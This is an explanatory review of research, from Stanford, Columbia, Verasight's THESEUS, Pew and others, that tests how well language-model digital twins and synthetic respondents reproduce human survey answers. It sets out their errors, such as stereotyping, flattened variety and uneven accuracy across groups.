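- how far accuracy falls as questions move away from what the interviews covered
- how much each additional piece of information about a person improves the predictions
- whether the agents reproduce known differences between demographic groups
- whether they do equally well with different question formats and answer scales
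- how quickly the predictions go out of date if nobody updates the agents

The Stanford data provide partial answers on two of these. Extra information seems to bring diminishing returns, since a fifth of the interview provided most of the benefit. The results on groups were mildly encouraging. Twins given only demographics matched the best-predicted ideological group 7.9 points more often than the worst-predicted one. With interviews and survey answers, the difference fell to 5.2 points, the same as the difference in people's own consistency. With the interview alone it was 6.9 points, which was not a reliable improvement. The study provides little evidence on how quickly the twins become outdated, because its second round came only two weeks after the first. That may be the most important item on Gallup's list for a pollster, since an agent that needs a new interview every few months loses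 much of its cost advantage.

### Twins and unfamiliar questions

Outside researchers have focused most on distance from the original data. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Columbia University, tested twins in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. *Science Advances* published it in 2026, and Science News covered the research that September in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026).

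The team built these twins from survey answers rather than interviews. They used an existing public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had answered more than 500 questions on their demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, which took them nearly two and a half hours on average. In an earlier test, twins made from these data had predicted people's answers 88 percent as accurately as people reproduced their own, slightly above the 85 percent in Stanford's study. The researchers then invited the same people back, and 1,784 of them took part in studies on topics such as sharing news articles, hiring by algorithm, luxury goods and online privacy. The twins, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

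Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer is to the person's on the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. The full twins averaged 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, a difference well within chance. Random answers scored 0.629, and the model with no information about the person scored 0.734, so on this measure some 500 answers about a person added almost no accuracy.

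A second measure gave more favorable results. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins who gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20 for full twins and 0.15 for demographic twins. The extra information did help to tell people apart, but 0.20 is weak, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

Correlations in this field need careful reading because researchers calculate them in two ways. The first compares one person's answers with their twin's across many questions. This correlation is usually high, since any model can predict that people in general trust nurses more than car dealers. The second, used by the Columbia team, compares many people's answers to a single question with their twins' answers, and shows how well the twins reproduce differences between people. Peng and colleagues point out that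 the much higher correlation in the original Stanford paper was of the first type.

The population results were no better. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which the researchers equate with the error of a survey of roughly ten people. The twins' answers varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Twins were also more trusting than their originals, more accepting of algorithmic hiring and less bothered by targeted advertising, so a technology company testing a product on them might overestimate how well people would receive it. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education.

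People tend to stick with a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic published experiment but did not show it in a new one designed to test the same tendency, which suggests that some earlier successes came from memorized results.

The Columbia team also tried two newer models, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but got its best results from GPT-4.1 with the randomness turned off.

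Park and colleagues responded in their revision by repeating some of the Columbia team's checks on their own data. On the GSS, their demographic twins had the same fault. Their answers matched those of a blank twin, given no information about the person, 75 percent of the time, and the person's own answers only 61 percent. Adding interviews and survey answers did produce twins of particular people, which matched the person 73 percent of the time and the blank twin 64 percent.

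Both results can be right if the value of the data depends on the question, and Ahn and colleagues found strong signs that it does. They reanalyzed the Columbia data and three other datasets, splitting each answer into the average for that question and the person's difference from that average. Where people had answered the same questions twice, about 61 percent of the variation in these differences was stable, so a perfect twin could predict it. The twins in that dataset predicted about 5 percent. Most of the stable part was specific to the question. For example, someone may be conservative about taxes and liberal about drugs, and a general portrait of the person will not reveal that unless it covers one of those subjects.

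On ten questions about support for policies, the twins recovered about a quarter of this question-specific variation. On 29 questions about other things, they recovered less than a hundredth, probably because the portraits included party and ideology, which predict policy views well but are little help in predicting, for example, reactions to a pricing puzzle. This would make twins better suited to political polling than to market research, but the evidence on politics conflicts, since Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others.

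Ahn and colleagues also found that, in all four datasets, predicting each participant's answer with the other participants' average was more accurate than using the twins, by 1 to 3 points out of 100. This method can't replace a survey, because finding the average requires one. But the result shows that an accuracy score may reflect little knowledge of the individual. In the equivalent test, Stanford's interview twins scored 69.4 percent, compared with 59.3 percent for predicting the most common answer. This is the best evidence that those twins capture something about the individual.

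Training a model on human answers, the other remedy that companies propose, improved one kind of accuracy but reduced another. After the Columbia team trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. But the predictions captured less than half as much as before of how people differed from one another on a given question. The answers were more varied but often matched to the wrong people, as with the shuffled twins in the table.

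### Interviews tested by Prolific and Adobe

The Columbia twins don't show whether real conversations would have worked better than questionnaires. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a more direct test by Prolific, a company that supplies human participants for online studies and so competes with AI respondents. Its researchers surveyed 996 Americans, chosen to be politically representative, on political and consumer questions, and an AI moderator interviewed them. The researchers then tried to reproduce the survey with a language model, giving it first no information, then demographic personas, then demographics plus word-for-word interview transcripts.

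The baseline was a single request for the model to estimate how the whole public would answer. Simulating 996 people from their demographics produced roughly three times as much error, because the personas converged on stereotyped answers. Adding the interview transcripts restored about half of the lost variety, but the simulated people were still less accurate than the single request.

This agrees better with the Stanford results than it first appears to. Both teams found that interviews correct about half of the distortion that demographic personas introduce into the spread of opinion. But Park and colleagues measured improvement against those personas, which are a weak baseline, while Prolific's researchers also asked whether simulating individuals was necessary at all. They concluded that it isn't for a client who wants only the topline. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith,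 2026) reports that Pew Research Center also got poor results when it used digital twins to measure public opinion.

When the researchers had each simulated person give a probability for every answer instead of choosing one, the error fell by 35 to 48 percent, more than expected. But no method came as close to the original survey as a second sample of humans did. The worst method for reproducing the full distribution of answers was also among the best at identifying the most popular answer. A vendor could therefore advertise a high success rate at predicting the most popular answer with a method that gets the percentages badly wrong.

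Adobe, the software company, tested AI twins for deciding which products to develop, the use that most resembles Simile's business. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, recruited 51 American office workers, who answered interview questions about how they work with documents and then rated four proposed AI tools, including one that turned documents into interactive audio and one that highlighted key passages. Three days later the workers rated the tools again. The workers' AI twins, built with a method closely modeled on Stanford's and running on GPT-4o, rated the same proposals.

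People gave exactly the same rating the second time in 44.6 percent of cases, far below the 80 percent or so on the GSS, perhaps because they were judging products that did not exist yet. Interview twins matched people's ratings in 30.0 percent of cases, a normalized accuracy of 67 percent. Twins with only basic facts about the person and their job matched in 25.9 percent, and twins with no information in 25.6 percent. The interview twins' lead of about 4 points was not statistically significant. With 51 people, the study could easily have missed a small real benefit, but given its results, we cannot be confident that interviews will work as well for new products as they did for the GSS.

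The interviews helped more with the overall distribution of answers. Wang and Siu measured how far, on average, the twins' ratings would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of the people's ratings. On the seven-point questions, the distance was 1.06 points with no information, 0.39 with basic facts and 0.23 with the interview. The last figure is close to the 0.18 between the workers' own two sessions. On whether they would recommend the tool, however, the interview barely improved on the basic facts (0.49 against 0.51), and both distances were far above the 0.21 between the workers' two sessions.

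A more practical weakness was that the twins' comments understated opposition to the audio tool. They raised the same broad themes as the workers, such as listening to contracts on the way to work and worries about accuracy and privacy. But about 30 percent of the workers rejected the idea outright. One said the tool would be useless because it ran only on a phone and the work happened on a computer. Only one of the 51 twins was comparably negative, and the others phrased even their criticism as advice for improving the product. A company that relied on the twins would have had a sensible list of features but little idea that nearly a third of its potential customers did not want the product.

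## Morris's experiments with AI respondents

Morris published his first experiment with AI respondents in August 2025, two weeks before his article calling them inaccurate, and four more by June 2026. Each compared AI answers with those of real people on the panel of Verasight, the firm that runs his polls. Ben Leff co-wrote the later studies, and Peter Enns co-wrote two of them. Leff and Enns founded Verasight together in 2020, according to the firm's *The limits of synthetic data for consumer research*.

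### Simple personas

Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, began with a June 2025 survey of 1,500 American adults. He wrote a persona for each of them, giving age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party, and asked a language model which answer that person would most likely choose. He tried several OpenAI models, and GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap one, did better than the rest, including the newer GPT-5.

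He used mean absolute error, which is the gap between the AI and human percentages for each answer option, averaged over the options. Among the AI respondents, 39 percent approved of the job Donald Trump was doing as president and 60 percent disapproved, compared with 42 and 55 percent of people. Another 3 percent of people, but almost no AI respondents, said they didn't know. The gaps of 3, 5 and 3 points average about 4. The worst model's average error was 23 points.

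The 4-point figure included larger errors that partly canceled out. The model classified about a fifth of Trump's opponents as supporters, and a similar share of his supporters as opponents. These errors canceled less within subgroups. For example, 85 percent of simulated Black respondents disapproved of Trump, compared with 70 percent of real ones. The average error for subgroups was 8 points, and the error for some small groups reached 30. Part of that 30 may be noise in the human survey, since a group of 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points.

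Morris also asked about limiting local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes, a proposal too new to appear much in the model's training data. Among people, 28 percent favored limits, 43 percent wanted to keep the rules and 29 percent didn't know. Among AI respondents, 59 percent favored limits, 41 percent wanted to keep the rules and none were unsure. A campaign relying on the simulation would have believed that the less popular side led by 18 points.

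The "don't know" answers are missing partly because Morris asked for each persona's most likely answer, which is rarely "don't know" for any kind of person. His result is therefore good evidence against a common way of using chatbots as respondents, but weaker evidence about how much information the models contain.

### Adding information about each person

Companies that sell AI respondents could reply that the model needed to know more about the people it was imitating. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) therefore also gave the model official records of whether each person had voted in the 2024 primary and general elections, and then the person's opinion of Trump's tariffs. They also told the model to reason step by step, and tried GPT-5 again.

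Morris and colleagues compared four set-ups on three questions, and a different set-up was the most accurate on each. The one with the most information came within 1 point of the survey on voting for Congress but was the worst of the four on Trump's approval. On whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or give them a path to legal status, it was off by 11.3 points. The added opinions made the model better at matching individuals but didn't correct the totals. They warn that a firm that adjusts its system until it reproduces the last election could make it less accurate on other subjects.

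For the next study, *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior*, Morris and Leff (2025) surveyed 1,519 adults about coffee and simulated them with GPT-5. The average error with demographic personas was 19.8 points. In the simulation, 91 percent of people drank coffee every day and 0 percent never drank it, compared with 56 and 17 percent of real people. When offered six imaginary autumn drinks, 66 percent of the AI respondents chose one called Autumn Ember. Real people split almost evenly among four of the drinks, with about a fifth choosing each.

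The researchers then told the model how often each person drank coffee, what kinds they drank, how much they spent and how often they went to Starbucks. The error fell from 20 points to 9 on whether Starbucks is expensive compared with other chains, and from 18 to 11 on the autumn drinks. These errors are still large, and still no simulated respondent said that Starbucks' prices were about the same as its competitors'.

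This Verasight result comes closest to testing Simile's idea, and it supports it. The firm's June 2026 report omits the coffee study from its review of earlier work, which concludes that more information "does not reliably help". Both findings can hold if the relevance of the information matters more than the amount. Knowing that someone voted adds little to what their party already suggests about their views on immigration, but knowing their coffee habits helps a lot in predicting their opinion of Starbucks. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern in twins built from long questionnaires.

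### Fifty-two questions from other researchers

For their next test, Verasight's researchers invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions. Morris and Leff (2026) put these questions to 2,000 adults in December 2025 and to GPT-5.2, and reported the results in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* The main results cover 52 questions, with 305 answer options, on politics, health care, society, education, technology and daily life.

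The average error was 14.5 points. That is large because the questions had about six options each, so the average option attracted only 17 percent of people. Measured by total variation distance, which Simile's chief executive prefers, the error was about 0.43 per question, nearly three times his limit of 0.15.

The model's average error was lowest on politics, at 12.1 points, and highest on health care, at 23.4. It did well on questions where party loyalty largely determines the answer, missing by 2.5 points on restricting Black Lives Matter protests and by 3.8 on whether people would like to visit an imaginary "Trump Land" theme park. It was off by 30 points on whether people had received inadequate medical care, which can't be inferred from demographic traits.

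The detailed tables in Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* give examples of such errors. All of the AI respondents said a college degree was "somewhat important" in today's job market, compared with 43 percent of the people. Another question asked how often it had been easy to get health care. Among people earning under $50,000, 33 percent answered "usually", as did 34 percent of those earning over $150,000. In the simulation, the figures were 0 and 96 percent. Income apparently determined the model's answers.

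Morris and Leff excluded questions that allowed several answers because the model did so badly on them. It never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40 percent of people selected.

A weakness of these studies was that the model gave only one answer for each persona. Jang and colleagues showed that chatbots can describe a range of opinion better than they can simulate it one respondent at a time. A fairer test would have the model give probabilities.

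### THESEUS

The fifth study did so. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to build the strongest version of the method they could, which they called THESEUS, after the Greek myth. THESEUS had to create its own population, whereas earlier personas had copied the people in the survey being predicted.

The experiment started with records of 1,000 adult citizens drawn from the American Community Survey, a very large US Census Bureau survey. Each record gave a real person's age, sex, race, education, income and location, and the researchers added facts about the area, such as its median income and its 2020 vote.

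Census records don't include political opinions, so the researchers had to estimate them. They pooled ten Verasight surveys from May 2025 to March 2026, with about 15,000 respondents, and fitted statistical models that predict five traits from a person's demographics and location: party, ideology, 2024 vote, whether their finances had improved, and where they get their news. They then used the models to assign these traits to each agent. Collecting that many interviews would cost about $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's panel, so the method costs far more than asking a chatbot.

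Next, they gave GPT-5.4 each agent's profile and 16 survey questions, and asked for the probability of each answer. One agent might be 65 percent likely to approve of Trump, 30 percent likely to disapprove and 5 percent likely to be unsure. Using probabilities avoids forcing each agent into its most likely answer. Finally, they weighted the agents to match the census on demographics and the 15,000 respondents on political traits, then added up the probabilities.

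The table shows the error on every question. The last column converts it to total variation distance, which is the average error times the number of options, divided by two.

| Question | Answer options | Average error (points) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 0.03 |
| Trump approval | 3 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| High-skill immigration | 5 | 4.1 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of voting | 5 | 4.3 | 0.11 |
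| Cost of Iran operation | 3 | 4.6 | 0.07 |
| More parties in Congress | 3 | 5.2 | 0.08 |
| Tariffs | 5 | 5.3 | 0.13 |
| Pardons for January 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 0.08 |
| Higher taxes on corporations and the rich | 6 | 6.1 | 0.18 |
| Single-payer health care | 5 | 6.5 | 0.16 |
| Direction of the country | 4 | 7.8 | 0.16 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 0.13 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 0.14 |
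| Considering a third-party candidate | 5 | 10.1 | 0.25 |
| Federal budget trade-off | 4 | 11.0 | 0.22 |
| Awareness of the Venezuela strike | 5 | 12.8 | 0.32 |

The average error over the 16 questions was 6.6 points. The error was smallest on the two questions that pollsters ask most often. Morris and colleagues say that party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95 percent of the variation in answers to both, and the model could also learn from thousands of published polls on them. The error was largest on how much people had heard about the January 2026 strike in which US forces captured Venezuela's president. Knowing someone's party does not help to predict whether they have been following the news.

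Morris and his co-authors concluded that digital twins can't replace human respondents "in any way we've tried". But THESEUS did fairly well by the standard Park gave Sequoia Capital's interviewer. Ten of the 16 questions fall below his limit of 0.15, and the average is 0.14. Much of the disagreement between Morris and Simile is therefore about how accurate an answer has to be.

Some of the error may come from the researchers' instructions. To correct the earlier shortage of "don't know" answers, they told the model that such answers should make up 2 to 5 percent of responses to familiar questions and 18 to 35 percent of responses to obscure ones. They listed DC statehood, budget trade-offs, third-party reform and deportation policy as examples of subjects that many Americans have never considered. Four of the five largest errors were on those subjects. If people had firmer opinions about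 deportation than the researchers assumed, for example, the instruction would have made the simulation worse.

### Comparison with a real poll

A real poll of 1,000 people would not match the benchmark perfectly either. To find out how close it would come, Morris and colleagues drew 1,000 people at random from their own survey data, compared the result with the full data, and repeated this 100 times. They call the average difference the sampling floor. For an answer chosen by a share $p$ of the population, a random sample of $n$ people will typically be off by about

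$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 people, that is about 1.3 points for an answer that half the population gives and 1.0 for an answer that a fifth gives. THESEUS came close to the floor on Trump's approval and the vote for Congress. By the same formula, a random sample of fewer than 500 people would match the 1.8-point error on the vote for Congress, and a sample of fewer than 40 would match the overall error of 6.6 points.

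Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. If the 6.6 points were mostly sampling error, the increase should have cut the error by about two-thirds, to 2.2 points. By comparison, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 people and had a margin of sampling error of 1.6 points.

The floor assumes a perfect random sample, so it leaves out the other errors in real polls. Stevenson (2026) reports in *How polls, forecasts got Mississippi Senate race so wrong* that polls in the 2026 midterm elections understated Democratic support by an average of 3.4 points across 88 contests that Morris reviewed. An AI estimate that is 4 or 5 points off therefore compares better with an actual poll than with a perfect random sample. Even allowing for this, the AI results on Venezuela and the federal budget remain poor.

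### Errors by party

THESEUS was least accurate when the researchers divided its agents by party. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The answers from both parties' agents were too close to an even split, so the Democrats were not liberal enough and the Republicans not conservative enough. These errors partly canceled out in the national total.

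This surprised Morris and colleagues, and it is the opposite of what other tests have found. In the first Verasight study, the AI-generated Black respondents were too uniformly opposed to Trump, and *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026) reports that AI respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups.

The most likely explanation is how THESEUS assigned political traits. It predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate models, each using only demographics and location. Suppose a group of voters is half Democrats and half Republicans, and all of them voted for their own party's candidate in 2024. If one model assigns party and another assigns votes, each in the right proportion but independently of the other, half of the agents labeled Democrats will have voted for Trump. The group's overall vote is still evenly split, but its Democrats and Republicans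 no longer differ in how they voted.

Demographics predict both party and vote, so the real effect would be weaker than in this example. But it would still produce the pattern the researchers found: accurate national results on partisan questions, but results by party that are too close to even. It would also explain why they did not see the same flattening among Black voters, young people or college graduates, whose race, age and education came directly from census records.

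### What helped and what did not

The largest improvement came from making the model reason before it answered. The researchers had it consider each agent's party and ideology, then their past vote, demographics and how closely they followed the news, and write two or three sentences about the agent's likely outlook. This cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. They think the reasoning kept the model using the profile throughout a long list of questions, when it might otherwise have started to give generic answers.

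Step-by-step reasoning had not reliably helped in the 2025 study. One difference is that the earlier instructions told the model to reason to itself and return only the answer. An older chatbot reasons in the text it writes, so those instructions kept it from reasoning.

Giving the agents current news made most answers worse. The researchers supplied a briefing on each subject and an estimate of national opinion, and the agents treated both as instructions. If the briefing suggested that 55 percent of the public opposed a policy, opposition among both conservative and liberal agents moved toward 55 percent, so the differences between the two groups shrank.

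The same kind of information did help when the researchers applied it after the agents had answered. In this version, the model separately estimates national opinion, and the researchers move the agents' overall result halfway toward that estimate. They do it by shifting every agent's log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no") by the same amount:

$$\log\frac{p_i'}{1-p_i'}=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}+\delta$$

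Suppose one agent is 90 percent likely to support a policy and another is 30 percent likely, for an average of 60 percent, while the direct estimate is 50 percent. The adjustment lowers the average to 55 percent by moving the agents to about 87 and 23 percent, so their views still differ widely. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the adjusted result is partly a forecast of the national total rather than purely a simulated poll.

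GPT-5.4 and its smaller version were about equally accurate, and combining GPT with Anthropic's Claude left the overall error almost unchanged. Morris had already argued in March on 50+1 (2026), his polling-average site, that AI estimates from different sources would share their mistakes because they draw on similar text, assumptions and earlier polls. Averaging them would therefore remove less error than averaging independent surveys does.

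### Which findings apply to Simile

Morris and his co-authors call their agents digital twins but, unlike Simile, did not interview the people behind them. The "background interview" that THESEUS gives the model is a list of census facts and estimated opinions, written as questions and answers. In a talk to market researchers, transcribed in *The limits of synthetic data for consumer research* (Quirk's), Leff called the Stanford team's interviews "a completely different approach", though he thought that similar concerns applied.

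The errors by party are the least likely to carry over to twins. A twin of a real Republican has that person's ideology and voting history, so its traits fit together. The huge errors on personal experience may not carry over either. A model can't tell from someone's age and income whether a doctor has treated them badly, but it can if they described it in their interview. The coffee study suggests that such information helps a great deal when it concerns the subject of the question.

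Morris and his co-authors attribute 3.6 of THESEUS's 6.6 points of error to the estimated political traits and 3.0 to the language model. If that were right, twins of real people could avoid more than half the error. But the 3.6 points measure how far the estimated traits were from the survey totals for those traits, and the weighting should have corrected much of that difference before it affected the 16 questions. The model could therefore account for much more than 3.0 points. The 52-question study also gives some reason to doubt that real traits solve the problem, because its personas included people's actual party and 2024 vote and were still off by 12.1 points on politics.

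The Columbia team's questionnaire-based twins shared THESEUS's weakness on new or obscure subjects, and interview twins probably do too. Detailed knowledge of individuals also does not guarantee accurate totals, since even the best Stanford twins were typically off by the equivalent of about 8 points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question.

The finding about 5,000 agents should apply to any system whose agents share a bias, including Simile's. The warning that accuracy on one question is a poor guide to accuracy on the next should apply to these systems too, and Simile's planned "confidence model" would have to solve that problem.

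Verasight sells surveys and was judging a competitor to them, which could distort the results in either direction. The 15,000 respondents who supplied the agents' political traits and weights also supplied the benchmark answers, which probably made the test easier for THESEUS than a comparison with an outside survey would have been. Any flaw in the panel would also make the benchmark wrong. The panel seems sound on politics. Morris (2026) reports in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that his final poll before the midterms had Democrats 12 points ahead in the national House vote, when other polls averaged about 9 and the result was heading for about 14. This is weaker evidence of the panel's accuracy on coffee or health care.

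On the other hand, the authors' business gives them little reason to keep improving a system that could replace their product. They did publish their prompts and prominently report the questions on which THESEUS succeeded, and they later tried the approach on elections that had not yet happened, in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. But they did not train a model on survey answers for THESEUS, although they thought it might improve accuracy. They reasoned that training a model to answer questions about new events would require surveying people about those events first, which would already give the client the answer.

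## Other comparisons of AI answers with opinion surveys

Pew Research Center published its own test, *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith et al., 2026), on 30 September 2026. Pew has less money at stake in this dispute than Verasight or Simile because it does not sell surveys, although its reputation rests on interviewing people. The study examined whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls, and its headline answer was "Not really". The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

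A chapter of the report, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026), describes two faults behind this result. The twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, and they made some answers look nearly universal when people were divided.

An error about Republicans shifts a national estimate more than an equal error about Black adults, because there are more Republicans. A 15-point error about a group that makes up 12 percent of the population moves the national estimate by only 1.8 points, while the same error about a group that makes up 30 percent moves it by 4.5. A buyer who checks only the national estimate could therefore miss a serious error about a small group.

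In May, Pew Research Center had similarly summarized earlier studies, including some of its own, as showing that AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate how much people disagree. A simulation can exaggerate differences between groups and also understate disagreement because most disagreement is among members of the same group. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, equally large group support a policy. The variance of yes-or-no answers is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share who answer yes, so it is 0.25 for the whole population and 0.24 within each group. This means 96 percent of the variance is within the groups and 4 percent is between them. If the simulation shows one group as entirely in favor and the other as entirely opposed, all of the variance is between the groups.

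### A favorable result and its benchmark

A study of Electric Twin, a company that sells AI respondents, was much more positive. According to CMOtech UK, a trade publication, the study found that Electric Twin's results were close to those of human samples. It also found that how a survey recruits participants can by itself change the conclusions a company draws. Michael Muthukrishna, a professor of economic psychology, called the study evidence that "a synthetic audience can stand in for a human panel". He said the simulated answers were within the same range as real people's on most questions.

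How impressive that is depends on the width of the range. If three online panels put support for a proposal at 40, 48 and 55 percent, a simulation that reports 54 percent is within the human range, but it is 12 points off if the true figure is 42. Electric Twin's result could therefore be correct without contradicting Pew's, because matching a typical online panel is easier than matching a high-quality poll. The typical panel may also be the more relevant comparison for a company that would otherwise have used one. The study suggested using synthetic audiences for exploratory work before larger human studies.

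### When the average beats the simulation

One of the main attractions of AI respondents is the ability to question any group at any time. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested how well three leading models represent groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. It compared the models' answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values.

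The survey's overall average was a more accurate estimate of the views of particular groups, such as women or poor people, than the answers the models gave using personas.

A simulation can lose this contest even when it knows which group is more supportive. Take two equally large groups whose true support is $d$ points above and below the average. Suppose the simulation's overall result is off by $c$ points, and it reports a gap between the groups that is $k$ times the real one. The average errors for the two groups are then

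$$\text{using the overall average: } d \qquad\qquad \text{using the simulation: } \max\left(|c|,\ |k-1|\,d\right)$$

The simulation is more accurate than the overall average only if its overall error is less than half the real gap between the groups, and the gap it reports is in the right direction and less than twice the real size. If true support is 54 percent in one group and 46 percent in the other, the overall average of 50 is off by 4 points for each. A simulation that reports 60 and 50 percent has the right order and nearly the right gap, but its errors of 6 and 4 points average 5. Many demographic groups differ by less than 10 points, so a simulation with an overall error of 5 or 6 points will often be less accurate than the overall average.

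The average comes from a human survey, as in the similar test of digital twins by Ahn and colleagues, so a client without a survey could not use it. Ratto's result should worry a client who has a survey and hopes personas will add detail about groups too small to measure, because the personas could make the estimates worse.

Across all questions, the models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The Columbia team found the same pattern for income and education in its twins. Ratto warns of harm if organizations use simulated groups to design policies or to guide counseling on health and employment. For example, a public agency might consult simulated low-income patients because real ones seldom answer surveys, and get less reliable answers than it would for wealthier patients.

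### Do AI respondents exaggerate group differences or flatten them?

Pew found that AI respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups, whereas in Verasight's THESEUS experiment, Morris and colleagues found that simulated Democrats and Republicans gave answers that were too similar. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Morris and colleagues did not find this excess similarity among Black voters, young people or college graduates.

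The way the model answers could explain some of what remains. THESEUS asked for the probability of each answer, while many other studies have each AI respondent choose one. If every agent gives its group's most common answer, this can exaggerate or erase differences between groups. For example, when 90 percent of one group and 60 percent of another say yes, all the agents in both groups say yes.

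The table shows the gap each method would report between two groups of equal size on two such questions. In the last row, 15 percent of each group's agents have traits that lead the model to answer as if they belonged to the other group.

| Who answers, and how | Gap when true support is 60% and 40% | Gap when true support is 90% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20 points | 30 points |
| Agents that all give their group's most common answer | 100 points | 0 points |
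| Agents that give accurate probabilities | 20 points | 30 points |
| Agents that give accurate probabilities, 15% with the wrong traits | 14 points | 21 points |

Asking for probabilities can therefore explain why THESEUS did not exaggerate party differences, but not why it flattened them, because accurate probabilities would have left the gap unchanged. The most likely cause of the flattening is still that THESEUS assigned party, ideology and past vote separately. If $e$ is the share of agents in each group with the wrong traits, the gap shrinks to $1-2e$ times its real size. For example, if 90 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans support a policy, and 15 percent of the agents in each group have the wrong traits, the simulated figures would be 78 and 22 percent. These 12-point errors are about as large as those Morris and colleagues reported for the two parties.

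Ratto's results suggest that the type of question matters too. Depending on the topic, the models either compressed or exaggerated differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions they erased differences in people's experiences, such as their access to services, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. Always choosing the most common answer could produce both distortions. It could also explain why Verasight's 52-question study found the opposite error on access to health care. Rich and poor people gave almost identical answers, but the simulation showed a 96-point gap between them. When a question has several answer options, a slight change in their estimated probabilities can switch a whole group to a different answer.

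But the answering method can't be the only cause, because Ratto also found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. We also can't tell from Pew's nearly universal answers how the twins produced them. A model will create false unanimity if it always picks the most likely answer, but also if it gives probabilities and puts 95 percent on a stereotype.

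The studies differ in their models, questions, personas and groups, so comparing their results cannot show how much each cause contributes. An experiment could measure this by giving the same model the real traits of the same people and asking every question twice, once for a single answer and once for probabilities. If the party gap were too large with single answers but about right with probabilities, the answering method would be the cause of the exaggeration. If the gap were still too small with probabilities, the explanation based on THESEUS's assigned traits would be wrong, and the model itself would be the more likely cause.

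Gong, Sanders and Schneier asked the model for each group's overall result. This avoided both problems, because there were no individual agents whose traits could conflict or whose single answers could hide a minority view. That may be one reason their method usually did better than simulating individuals, although a stereotype in the model can still affect the estimate directly.

### Faults that researchers found in older models

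Researchers had found most of these problems by 2024. The early results that encouraged researchers were about voting, which is unusually easy to predict because of party loyalty. *AI-generated survey data*, an online review of the research, gives a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 between the votes GPT-3 predicted and those respondents reported across the ANES election surveys from 2012 to 2020.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, covered a much wider range of subjects. They compared the probabilities that language models gave to the answers in Pew surveys with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Each group's answers were closer to those of the country as a whole than any model's were. Training on human feedback, which companies use to make chatbots more helpful, made the match worse. One OpenAI model trained this way gave Joe Biden an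 approval rating of more than 99 percent. Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group reduced the mismatch somewhat but did not remove it.

This is a plausible reason for the difficulty in simulating Republicans that Pew still reports. If training moves a model's own answers toward liberal views, a persona has to shift them further to match a typical Republican's. The shift may be too small, or so large that the answers become a caricature. But Santurkar and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, so their study cannot show how much this contributes to errors today.

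In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) examined both average answers and the relationships between answers. They gave ChatGPT personas based on real ANES respondents and asked how warmly each persona felt toward various social and political groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average scores were close to those of the human respondents, but the individual scores varied less.

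The researchers then ran the same regressions on the human and the simulated data. Regression is a statistical method that estimates how much answers differ with one trait, such as age, when the other traits stay the same. In 48 percent of cases, the two estimates differed by more than chance could explain, and in about a third of those they pointed in opposite directions. An analyst using the simulated data might have concluded that older people felt warmer toward a group when they actually felt colder. This matters to anyone who commissions a survey to find out why people hold an opinion or whom to try to persuade.

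The 2026 studies still find several of these faults:

- **Too little variety.** Pew's twins gave nearly universal answers to some questions, and GPT-5.4 understated how much Singaporeans differ.
- **Distorted relationships.** The revised Stanford twins held attitudes that were too closely tied to ideology, although interviews and survey answers reduced the problem a great deal.
- **Uneven accuracy.** Ratto found larger errors for disadvantaged groups, and Pew for Republicans and Black adults.
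- **Sensitivity to the prompt.** Bisbee and colleagues found that small changes in wording altered the results. With more recent models, changing only the order in which the prompt lists a person's traits can still move a national estimate by ten points or more.

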